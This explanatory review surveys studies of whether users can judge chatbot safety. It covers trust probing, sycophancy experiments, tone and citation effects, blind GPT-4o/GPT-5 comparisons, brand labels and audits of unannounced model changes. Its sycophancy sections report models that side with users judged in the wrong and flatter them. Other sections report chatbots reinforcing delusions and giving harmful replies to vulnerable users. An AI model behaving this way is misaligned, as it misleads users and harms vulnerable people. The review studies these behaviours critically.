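Shekar and colleagues asked people to react to answers rather than look for mistakes, and people who are looking for mistakes might do better. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to check whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants could talk to it about anything and flag whatever bothered them. They held 551 conversations, mostly on subjects from their everyday use of AI, and often did not find the problems they had expected. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to flag anything.

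After the search, participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before, and this happened whether or not they had found a problem.

How they searched helps explain why they found so little. Many treated the session as an audit, asking trick questions and concluding that the chatbot was reliable if it didn't slip up, according to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*. They tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for breaking the law. Tolsdorf says that lay users seem to lack effective ways to test a model systematically, particularly for subtler harms such as implicit bias. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still miss a possible heart problem, as noted earlier.

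People who look for failures in a chatbot and find none have reason to trust it somewhat more. Suppose a person thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be good, failing in 5% of conversations, or poor, failing in 20%. Participants averaged about two conversations each. Two conversations without a failure would happen 90% of the time with the good chatbot and 64% with the poor one, so the person's confidence that the chatbot is good should rise from 50% to about 59%. One failure in two conversations should instead lower it to about 23%.

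The rise among people who did find a problem is therefore harder to justify. Some of them may have expected something much worse and been pleasantly surprised. Tolsdorf and colleagues think it more likely that people judged by performance and usefulness, and took the chatbot's output for deliberate reasoning. A chatbot that answers nineteen things quickly and well can absorb one bad answer without losing much credit, which is fair enough for recipes and much less so for drug doses. (The participants were looking for problems and bias in general, so nobody measured how many medically dangerous answers they would have caught.)

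### Answers that take the user's side

An answer can also do harm by being what the user wants to hear. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common it was. Across 11 models, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged that the poster behaved badly, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

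Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such answers affect readers. Two used written scenarios based on forum posts. Participants, who were not told the forum's verdict, imagined being someone it had judged to be in the wrong and read an AI reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

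People who discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right afterwards than people who talked to the disapproving one, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. The effects were larger in the scenarios, at 1.5 to 2 points for feeling in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. Cheng and colleagues also read the messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an approving one.

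Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic answers. They rated these answers 9–15% higher in quality and, in the live chat, were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. They also had more trust in the chatbot's competence and integrity. Many described it as objective, fair or honest. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, people mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to the flattering chatbot as after talking to the disapproving one.

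Users can rate the less safe model higher partly because they rate its answers before seeing the consequences. Someone who rates advice about a dispute at the end of a conversation has not yet sent an angry message or lost a friend. They also know only their own side of the dispute, and the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's view, so the answers seemed complete. The same could happen to someone who asks for reassurance about a symptom.

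A company that compared two versions of a model by user ratings would quickly notice a preference for the more sycophantic one. In the live chat, the sycophantic chatbot led by 0.46 points on the seven-point quality scale, and the published margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With those figures, about 150 ratings of each version would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant lead for the sycophantic one. Companies also train models on user preferences, so the same ratings can make the next version more sycophantic.

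According to the preprint, one chatbot in the live chat had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other had to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Nobody knew who had been at fault in these private conflicts, so the disapproving chatbot must have been unfair to some people, who had good reason to rate it lower. The study had no neutral chatbot because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The one-point difference therefore compares approval with disapproval, and doesn't show how far either chatbot moved people from what they already believed.

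The scenarios largely avoid this problem, because a large group of Reddit users, who were fallible but had no stake in the dispute, had already judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants still rated the approving reply higher, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. Cheng and colleagues kept the conflicts fairly minor to avoid distressing people, so the experiments don't show how strongly flattery would sway someone deciding whether to stop a medicine.

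Recognising flattery from an AI and resisting it appear to be separate skills. In one of the scenario experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. Participants who were told an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower, but the flattery shifted their judgement just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that warning labels had a similarly limited effect.

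### Friendly wording and lists of sources

People who can't judge the substance of an answer have to go by something else, such as its tone. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested the effect of tone. In the study, 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice trivia questions, each with a chatbot's suggested answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for three. For one question, about the single man-eating animal responsible for the most deaths, the right answer was a tigress from Champawat and the wrong suggestion was the Anopheles mosquito. About half the participants got a neutral chatbot. The others got the same content from a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep exploring the subject. Everyone could search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

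For a given person and question, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot, though the margin of error runs from barely any increase to almost four times. Yazan and colleagues stress this result because it suggests warmth can lead people into error. However, warmth raised the odds of accepting a right answer by nearly as much, an effect that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that a friendly tone makes people agree more, whatever the quality of the answer.

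Warmth did not significantly reduce the number of questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily choose another wrong one.

The browser records show that people checked non-AI websites no more often when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and the same was true of checks with other AI tools. Whether they checked depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited non-AI websites for all six questions and 63 for none, and those with more trust in chatbots checked less. People who felt familiar with the topic were more likely to go along with a wrong suggestion. In this experiment, wrong answers apparently didn't look more doubtful than right ones, although the advice to verify anything that looks doubtful assumes they do.

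Answering trivia is very different from a sensitive task, and participants could earn only ten pence a question. Yazan and colleagues cite experiments on more serious subjects. In one by Takayanagi and colleagues, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its advice was worse. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who answered medical questions with an AI's help checked facts less and did worse than people without AI. Web searches improved their results, but they still did worse.

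Citations should be a better cue than tone, since a reader can follow them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ten questions on any topic and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote all the answers. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Of those who saw citations, some got links to relevant web pages and the rest got links that the researchers took at random from other people's questions.

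Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Ding and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that even random citations increased trust, but the evidence for relevant citations is much firmer. They estimate that having citations added 0.39 points and that making them random reduced that gain by 0.27. An answer with random citations would then score only about 0.13 points higher than one with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

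Participants checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%, even though checking just meant holding the mouse over the number to see the web address. When they did check a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as one without citations (7.55, against 7.73), so checking seems to have removed the undeserved extra trust. Finding a random citation didn't make them noticeably more suspicious of the chatbot's later answers, although Ding and colleagues had expected it to.

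This is compatible with the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues described earlier, in which adding sources made people rely less on wrong answers. Sources can raise trust in general and still help people who read them and notice that they contradict the answer. Ding and colleagues measured trust in answers to people's own questions but did not check whether the answers were correct, so their experiment cannot show how often a citation led someone to accept a mistake.

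### From judging an answer to choosing a model

In all of these experiments, people judged single answers or talked to one chatbot. Nobody had to say which of two models would be safer for them. That task is easier in one respect, because two answers to the same question can contradict each other, which alerts the user that at least one is wrong, though not which. Participants in the trivia experiment who consulted another AI tool got more questions right, while those who visited ordinary websites showed no measurable improvement. However, the researchers had deliberately selected wrong answers that their own model gave only some of the time, so a second AI had a good chance of correcting them.

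A user who has no contradiction to go on must again count bad answers. The two invented models from earlier give unsafe answers 10% and 20% of the time. A user who rejected bad and good answers at the rates that Shekar and colleagues measured, 13% and 5%, would reject 5.8% of the first model's answers and 6.6% of the second's. To detect that difference, the user would have to ask each model about 14,300 questions, which would take 78 years at one question a day in total.

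Users can learn a model's manner far more easily than they can learn whether it is safe. Warmth and a readiness to agree can show in almost every reply, so a user could form a preference within days. The experiments on flattery suggest that users may prefer the model that gives worse advice.

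## Blind comparisons and the effect of the model's name

People may prefer one model to another because of its answers or because of what they already believe about it. A blind comparison hides the models' names, so only the answers can influence the choice. The best-known blind comparisons pair GPT-4o with GPT-5, because OpenAI's switch from one to the other in August 2025 started a public argument about which was better.

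### GPT-4o and GPT-5 without their names

VentureBeat reported that within two weeks of GPT-5's release, an anonymous developer put up a website where anyone could compare the two models. Visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds. In each round, they picked between two unlabelled answers to the same prompt, which might be about creative writing or a technical problem. At the end, the site showed which model they had favoured. A slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media had favoured GPT-5.

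Those posts are very weak evidence of what users in general prefer. VentureBeat doesn't say how many there were, and visitors chose whether to vote and whether to share their results. Someone who had been demanding GPT-4o back and then voted for GPT-5 might well not have posted the result. Individual results are also noisy. A visitor with no preference who chose at random in each of ten rounds would favour one model by 7–3 or more about 34% of the time.

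The developer told both models to write short answers without formatting "because else its too easy to see which one is which". This made the vote fairer, but it also removed some of the differences that users were arguing about. VentureBeat quotes one user who complained of getting a single sentence where the old model would have written a little paragraph.

Surge AI ran a more careful comparison, with 490 paid evaluators and 850 conversations. Each evaluator wrote a prompt on a subject such as sensitive life advice, or vented, and got a reply from each model, marked only "Model A" and "Model B" in random order. The evaluator then filled in 13 labels for each model, covering qualities such as tone, length, truthfulness and emotional intelligence, and gave an overall preference. Surge describes the preference scale as having seven points but lists eight options.

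GPT-4o won 48% of the comparisons and GPT-5 won 43%, with 9% tied. Surge says in one place that evaluators "slightly preferred" GPT-4o and in another that the preference was "clear". Without the ties, the split is about 408 to 366, and chance could easily produce a gap that size (p ≈ 0.13) even if a different person judged each conversation. Many evaluators must have judged more than one, which probably makes the result even less certain. Surge paid for the study itself and sells human evaluations and training data to AI companies, so it benefits if readers conclude that human judges catch what automatic tests miss.

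The labels are more informative than the overall vote. Evaluators found some problem with sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's, a difference far too large to be chance. In OpenAI's own tests, sycophantic replies also fell, from 14.5% to under 6%, according to VentureBeat. So as a group, people who didn't know which model they were reading noticed a difference that matters for safety, but one person would have needed about 160 conversations with each model to detect it.

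Noticing the flattery also didn't determine which model people preferred. When one evaluator complained about lack of success in dating, GPT-4o's reply included "you're worthy of love, just as you are", while GPT-5 suggested asking trusted friends for feedback. That evaluator preferred GPT-5 and faulted GPT-4o for offering only validation. In a different conversation, another evaluator felt that GPT-4o was like a friend with real insight, and found GPT-5 useful but thought it missed the longing behind the question.

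### Liking a model, recognising it and judging its safety

Both comparisons mainly measured which answers people liked. Neither asked people to name the model behind an answer or to say which answer would be safer to follow.

Recognising a model is probably easier than judging its safety. The website's developer expected visitors to recognise models by the length and formatting of their replies. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), classifiers identified with 98.3–99.2% accuracy which of three small open models had written a set of replies. The classifiers had trained on many labelled examples, though, and people may do much worse. Even someone who recognised every model would need to know how safe each one was.

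A model's manner is a poor guide to its safety. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) counted the harmful elements, or "red flags", in chatbots' responses to vulnerable users, and classed a trial as high-intensity harm if it contained at least five. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached that level in 10–23% of trials, compared with 76.7% for Replika, an AI companion app, and 92.5% for a companion persona listed as "CAI-Therapist". The companion apps recognised the user's situation about half the time, so a user could easily have felt understood while getting harmful replies.

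### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed the older models from ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT forum on Reddit filled with complaints, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. One user, whose post got 10,000 upvotes, said GPT-4o's warmth and understanding had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o would return. People also became attached to other companies' models. Earlier that month, about 200 people in San Francisco had held a funeral for Claude 3, which Anthropic had shut off.

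The protests suggest that heavy users notice changes in tone, but the protesters knew that the model had changed, and some may have found the new one cold because they expected to. Surge's evaluators had not been told of a change, but they also found GPT-4o less robotic and sometimes more emotionally intelligent, so the difference in tone was real.

It is much less clear that users noticed any change in safety. The complaints that Platformer and VentureBeat quote are about lost warmth, weaker creative writing, disrupted work and the removal of choice. None is about whether the new model was better or worse at spotting a crisis or giving safe advice. Keeman and Keeman found that these two qualities changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, while empathy scores hardly changed.

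Users had noticed one safety problem a few months earlier. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after people complained about "cartoonish" flattery, according to VentureBeat. Flattery is unusually easy to notice because it can affect the tone of almost every reply. Users would be less likely to notice that a model had become slightly worse at drug interactions, because it would sound the same as before.

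### The same AI under different names

Names and descriptions can change how people see an AI even when its answers stay the same. In an early experiment, *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, participants talked to the same AI after reading that it was caring, manipulative or without motives. People who perceived a caring motive found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, and the effect was stronger with a more sophisticated model. For this comparison, the researchers grouped people by the motive they perceived, which may differ from the one they had read about.

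Later experiments measured such effects. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or both. They rated the advice 0.28 standard deviations more reliable (d = 0.28) and 0.27 more empathic under the "human" label than under the "AI" label. These effects are small, and they concern the choice between a person and an AI rather than the choice among several chatbots.

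A country label had an effect of about the same size. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 US adults debated a chatbot for three rounds. Some read that it was DiscoveryAI, a new American model, and the others that it was ZhengheAI, a new Chinese one, but everyone talked to GPT-4o. Before the debate, people expected the two models to be equally competent but rated the "Chinese" one lower on benevolence and integrity (d = 0.26). If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one with the "American" model would have given the higher benevolence and integrity rating about 57% of the time.

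The chatbot then argued against each participant's own opinion. On average, people moved about 10 points towards its side on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference to how far they moved. So they trusted the "Chinese" model slightly less but were about as easily persuaded by it. (For some users, a country label is mainly a clue to where their data will go. Several Chinese interviewees in Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* felt safer with domestic tools for that reason.)

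Two experiments tested whether a medical-sounding name makes an AI seem safer, and their results differ. In *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, Liu and Zhang (2026) gave 491 people in China a description of either DocAI, designed for medical consultation, or ChatAI, designed for general use. People thought DocAI was less risky, by a little under half a standard deviation (partial η² = 0.047), but they saw no answers from either system. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which the advice supposedly came from ChatGPT, an "AI nurse" or a human nurse. Average credibility was 3.21 out of 5 for ChatGPT, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.53 for the human nurse. The difference between the two AI labels could easily be due to chance.

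A professional title may matter most when people have little else to go on, such as when they are choosing an app they have never tried. The American participants could read the advice, and many of them already knew ChatGPT, while the Chinese participants had only an invented name, a description and another user's supposed opinion. A title can also be badly misleading, as "CAI-Therapist" had the highest rate of high-intensity harm of the four companion configurations.

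*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* also varied the advice. Some participants read advice that fitted common sense, and others read accurate but counterintuitive advice, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux when the details made a heart attack unlikely. The counterintuitive advice scored 0.34 points lower for credibility, about the same as the gap between ChatGPT and the human nurse. In the chest-pain case it scored 0.48 points lower. A person who compares two models by how credible their advice seems will tend to favour the one that gives the expected answer, even when the other is more accurate.

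### Do labels still matter after use?

First impressions would do less harm if they wore off once people had used the product, but there is little evidence on whether they do. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered 365 people in the UK a choice between two versions of a fictional AI, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were GPT-4o mini. Fewer than 5% chose the three-star version when they saw only the star ratings, but 39% did when the researchers added an energy label that favoured it.

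In the group that saw the energy label, people who picked three stars were less satisfied afterwards (a median of 5.33 out of 7, against 6.00) and rated the quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, but participants chose their own version, and people who will give up two stars to save energy may be harder to please in other ways. Random assignment would have ruled that out. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found no lasting effect in a simpler task. Participants expected to do better with an input device when they believed AI was supporting it, but afterwards they rated it no more usable and performed no better. A label's influence could last longer with medical advice, which is harder to judge after use.

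None of these experiments measured the effect of a brand, which would require putting rival companies' names on the same answer. Some people trust a brand before using it. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but had never used it ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, and 60% did so for Gemini. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the same texts, but the judges were those three AI models. Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51%. This result doesn't show how people would respond to the labels, although researchers could use the same design with human judges.

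In a classroom study, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, had 24 students compare answers from GPT, Gemini and Claude to ten questions on digital circuits. The students knew which model was which and chose the pairs themselves. They most often named GPT as correct, but Gemini did best against the official solutions. All three models got the first seven questions wrong, yet the students called a wrong answer correct in 68% of their judgements on those questions. Because the study had no blind group, it can't show how much of this came from the models' names and how much from confident, tidy explanations.

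### The missing experiment

Searches of a preprint archive and a medical database found no study that asked laypeople which of two models was safer and then checked their choices against measured safety. The closest was *Evaluating Large Language Models for Preoperative Patient Education in Superior Capsular Reconstruction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compared Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro on shoulder surgery. Three doctors scored answers for potential harm, and Gemini did best. Five patients also preferred Gemini's material, but they read different documents from the ones the doctors had scored for harm, and rated them for readability, educational value and satisfaction, not safety.

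A proper test needs questions on which the models differ in safety. In *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, raters judged 90.6% of Gemini's answers safe and 62.3% of DeepSeek's. *Safety, accuracy, empathic communication, information quality, and readability* found that five chatbots gave unsafe answers to questions about a chronic bladder condition 5–9% of the time, with no significant difference between them. The bladder questions would be a useful check, because if most participants picked the same model as safer, they would probably be responding to something other than safety.

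Clinicians would score every answer in advance, without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers would randomly assign participants to one of three groups. Each participant would read ten randomly chosen questions, with an answer from each model, and say which model they liked better and which they thought was safer. If the models' names were hidden, participants would also guess which companies had made them.

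| Names shown | What the group's choices would reveal |
|---|---|
| None | Whether people can pick the safer model from its answers |
| The true names | Whether brands help them |
| The names swapped | Whether they follow the brand when it points the wrong way |

Suppose 57% of users picked the safer model when the names were hidden, 72% when the true names were shown, and 42% when the names were swapped. The names would then shift choices by 15 points in either direction, while users who saw only the answers would do just 7 points better than chance.

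With ten questions and safety rates like those for lung cancer, someone who recognised every unsafe answer would pick the safer model about 94% of the time. Someone who rejected 13% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, the rates that Shekar and colleagues measured, would do so about 57% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that 57% from guessing, the researchers would need roughly 380 people in each group, or about 1,140 in all, which is fewer than Landrum and colleagues recruited.

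The experiment would need several pairs of models, however many people took part. With only one pair, the safer model might also be the friendlier one, and participants could choose correctly just by picking the manner they liked. Some pairs should therefore have a warmer model that is also the more dangerous one. Participants who chose by warmth would do worse than chance on those pairs, while participants who could judge safety would do well on all of them.

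## Audits of unannounced changes under the same name

A user who found out which model was safest could lose that advantage as soon as the company changed the model but kept its name. The company can retrain the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, or store them less precisely to save money. It can also edit the system prompt or safety filters, change the search tools, or reduce the computing that the model may use on each answer. Abraham and Bucknall point out that current rules on AI mostly cover changes to the weights, although many changes happen outside them.

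Some changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of Grok on the social network X three times.

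*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) describes an early study of this kind of drift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that performance had improved on some tasks and worsened on others. But those were openly different versions, and it is harder to show that a company has changed a model without saying so.

### What companies disclose

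Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures how much an outsider could learn about unannounced changes to a model under the same name. It has 29 questions about a company's public documents, terms of service and API. Nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37 (44.4%), with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

Companies were much better at publishing information than at connecting it to their products. Eight of the nine keep a public record of changes and seven publish numerical safety results, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Of the seven with a suitable chatbot, only Mistral included chatbot updates in its change record for programmers. No company disclosed which model snapshot its chatbot used or let outsiders verify that the tested model was the one in use.

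OpenAI documented GPT-5 thoroughly, but users still can't tell whether the published safety scores apply to the model they use in ChatGPT. The 40-page system card gives scores for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking". Programmers can call a snapshot named "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI doesn't state in the card whether it tested that snapshot. OpenAI also doesn't publish which snapshot ChatGPT is running, or whether the app has the same system prompt and filters as in the test. Anthropic came closest to solving this problem by stating in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot, although some of the scores for dangerous capabilities were the highest from several internal snapshots.

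The name "deepseek-chat" has stayed the same in DeepSeek's API since May 2024, but Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name in 19 months. DeepSeek listed these releases in its changelog, so a careful programmer could have followed them. Someone who read that "deepseek-chat" had passed a safety test would need to know the date of the test and check whether the model had changed since.

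A single rater scored all nine companies. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but nobody independently rescored the companies, so a difference of a point or two between companies means little. The zeros are more reliable, because the researchers searched for counterexamples whenever every company scored zero on a question. The scorecard measures only disclosure, so a company could score badly without ever changing its model. OpenAI has the highest score even though it changes ChatGPT often.

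### Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 5

Outsiders can sometimes detect a change by asking the same question repeatedly. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked several models to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement began with accepted ideas about evolution and used them to support ethnic nationalism, a step that mainstream biologists reject. From 27 October to 3 November 2025, Grok 4's web version gave it scores ranging from 10 to 92, averaging 33.2. From 8 to 11 November, the scores were all between 70 and 75, averaging 71.0. Through the API, Grok 4 averaged 24.8 in both periods.

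The evidence that something changed on the website is strong. A model whose scores had been so scattered would be very unlikely to produce a whole set within five points of each other by luck. The API average stayed steady, which suggests that the change was specific to the website and makes the wording of the question an unlikely cause.

What xAI changed is much less certain. On 7 November, its owner, Elon Musk, reposted a message citing people inside the company about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI published no documentation. The website may instead have started using a different model. Later that month, Grok 4 Fast gave the same statement an average of 70.0 through the API, close to the website's new score. Scarso and colleagues say the change happened overnight, but at least five days passed between the two rounds of testing, so it could have been more gradual.

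A user who tested Grok with easy questions would have missed the change, which showed only in its ratings of the contested statement. In every round, all the models gave 95–100 on average to a well-established statement about evolution and 0–5 to a discredited one.

The Claude case relies on a different kind of evidence. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) used the chat interfaces available to the public. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked chatbots to score and briefly comment on 40 actions by US presidents and 15 imaginary reforms. Vasilyev also asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data ends.

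Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered "January 2026", but on 18–21 and 23–24 September it answered "End of August 2026", and its other answers also differed.

| Daily average for Sonnet 5 | "August" days | "January" days |
|---|---|---|
| Length of comments, in characters | 82.5 | 71.0 |
| Size of a reform's benefit (1–5) | 3.41 | 3.67 |
| How contested it rated the reforms (1–5) | 3.49 | 3.78 |
| Presidential actions scored zero | 4.6% | 2.1% |

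To see whether luck could explain this, Vasilyev left out one day on which Sonnet had given both dates and considered all 475,020 ways of choosing six of the other 29 days. Fewer than one in 10,000 of these choices gave a gap in comment length as large as the real one, and about four in 10,000 gave as large a gap in reform scores.

A model can be wrong about its own cutoff, so the date alone would be weak evidence. Vasilyev relies on the date changing together with answers to unrelated questions. The best evidence is from 22 September, in the middle of the unusual period, when Sonnet answered "January" again and its comments returned to their usual length. Vasilyev concludes that Anthropic was probably serving a different model or configuration under the same name. The test somewhat overstates the odds because it treats the days as interchangeable. Neighbouring days may resemble each other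 for other reasons, and the six days came in two clusters. The practical effect was modest, since Sonnet's scores for the presidential actions hardly changed in size.

Another change that month came in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, when the older Opus 5 was more neutral on five days. It gave 8% of presidential actions a score of zero on one effort setting and 14% on another, compared with 0.2–2.5% at other times. Asking for the cutoff would not have revealed this change, because the model's stated cutoff stayed the same throughout. Vasilyev picked out those five days after seeing the data and doesn't know what caused the change.

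These cases show that a model's judgements can change while its name stays the same. Neither study tested whether its advice on symptoms or debts changed too.

### The chat window and the API

Most published safety tests use the API, because a program can send thousands of questions through it cheaply. Their results apply to ordinary users only if the chat window gives similar answers.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested this with conversations about conspiracy theories, signs of mania and similar subjects. An AI model played a trusting user open to delusional ideas. It had the same 14 conversations, each 20 turns long, with GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the chat window. Two research assistants marked every harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and every protective one, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. Each instance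 counted for 1 to 3 points, depending on its strength, and a single reply could contain several.

| Average points per reply | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggestions of outside help (part of the row above) | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API. The 5.3-point gap in harmful behaviours is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 14 conversations on each side. GPT-5 looked slightly better through the API, but those differences are small enough to be due to chance.

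GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o both through the API and in the chat window, so an API test would have ranked them correctly. But it would have exaggerated the improvement, because GPT-4o had 6.5 times as many points for harmful behaviour as GPT-5 through the API and 3.3 times as many in the chat window. An API test would have been badly misleading about suggestions of outside help, which rose from almost nothing with GPT-4o to 1.50 with GPT-5 through the API but stayed about the same in the app.

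OpenAI's objection that CCDH had tested these models through the API was therefore reasonable. But in the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran, GPT-4o was safer in the chat window than through the API, while GPT-5 changed little. If the same were true of CCDH's prompts, testing in the chat window would have made GPT-5 look even worse compared with GPT-4o. This is only a guess, because CCDH's prompts were quite different. The donated ChatGPT histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella analysed avoid the problem, since they record what people saw in the product.

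The difference between API and web scores varies by model, so adding a fixed amount to an API score would not correct for it. In tests by Scarso and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro rated the pseudo-scientific statement 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web, while GPT-5.2 gave it about 20 on both. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate it in all 15 attempts on the web but gave it 25 every time through the API. The cause may be a system prompt, a filter, a difference in training or, in ChatGPT, a router that moves some sensitive conversations to another model.

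API results can also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues tested "gpt-5-chat-latest", an API name that OpenAI says points to the snapshot currently in ChatGPT. They compared their results from early October 2025 with another group's mid-August results for the same 14 opening prompts. In August, GPT-5's harmful behaviours had outweighed its protective ones by about ten to one. By October, the protective behaviours outweighed the harmful ones by a wide margin. GPT-4o's API results had barely changed, which suggests that a difference in method didn't cause the reversal. The timing also fits the October update for which OpenAI reported large safety gains.

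### How a statistical test finds a changed model

Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot the same question about chest pain ten times in March and ten times in April. Nine of the March answers recommend seeing a doctor, but only four of the April answers do. The same model can answer the same question differently each time, so the researcher needs to know how often a gap of five would appear if the model had not changed.

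A permutation test, the method that Vasilyev used, answers this by shuffling:

1. Put all 20 answers in one pile and remove the labels "March" and "April".
2. Shuffle them and deal them into two groups of ten.
3. Count how many answers in each group recommend a doctor, and note the gap.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Work out how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

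If the model hasn't changed, the labels are meaningless, so the real gap should be similar to the gaps from shuffled labels. A gap of five or more appears in 5.7% of shuffles, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. With 20 answers a month and the same proportions (18 and 8), a gap as large as the real one appears in only 0.2% of shuffles, so the researcher can be fairly confident that something changed.

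*Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies the same shuffling to whole texts, but measures how much two collections of answers differ instead of using a count. This needs a lot of text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. A model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and some APIs reveal the highest of these probabilities. The researchers repeatedly send the letter "x" and record the probabilities for the first piece of the reply. Retraining tends to alter all the weights, so even a meaningless prompt can reveal it. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the whole-text method.

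Only 23% of the API services that they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, revealed these probabilities. The later method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the words the model writes. It looks for prompts where two possible first words are nearly tied, so the model sometimes writes one and sometimes the other, even on its least random setting. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so the same word appears every time. The researchers used five such prompts and sent each one three times per check. If an unchanged model chose evenly between two words, it would give three identical answers to all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

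Both teams found changes in real services. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, none in OpenAI's 19 services. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. Two of the hosts replied that they could not share details. The word-based method flagged changes in 8 of 53 services in 23 days. In one case, the host's change record confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

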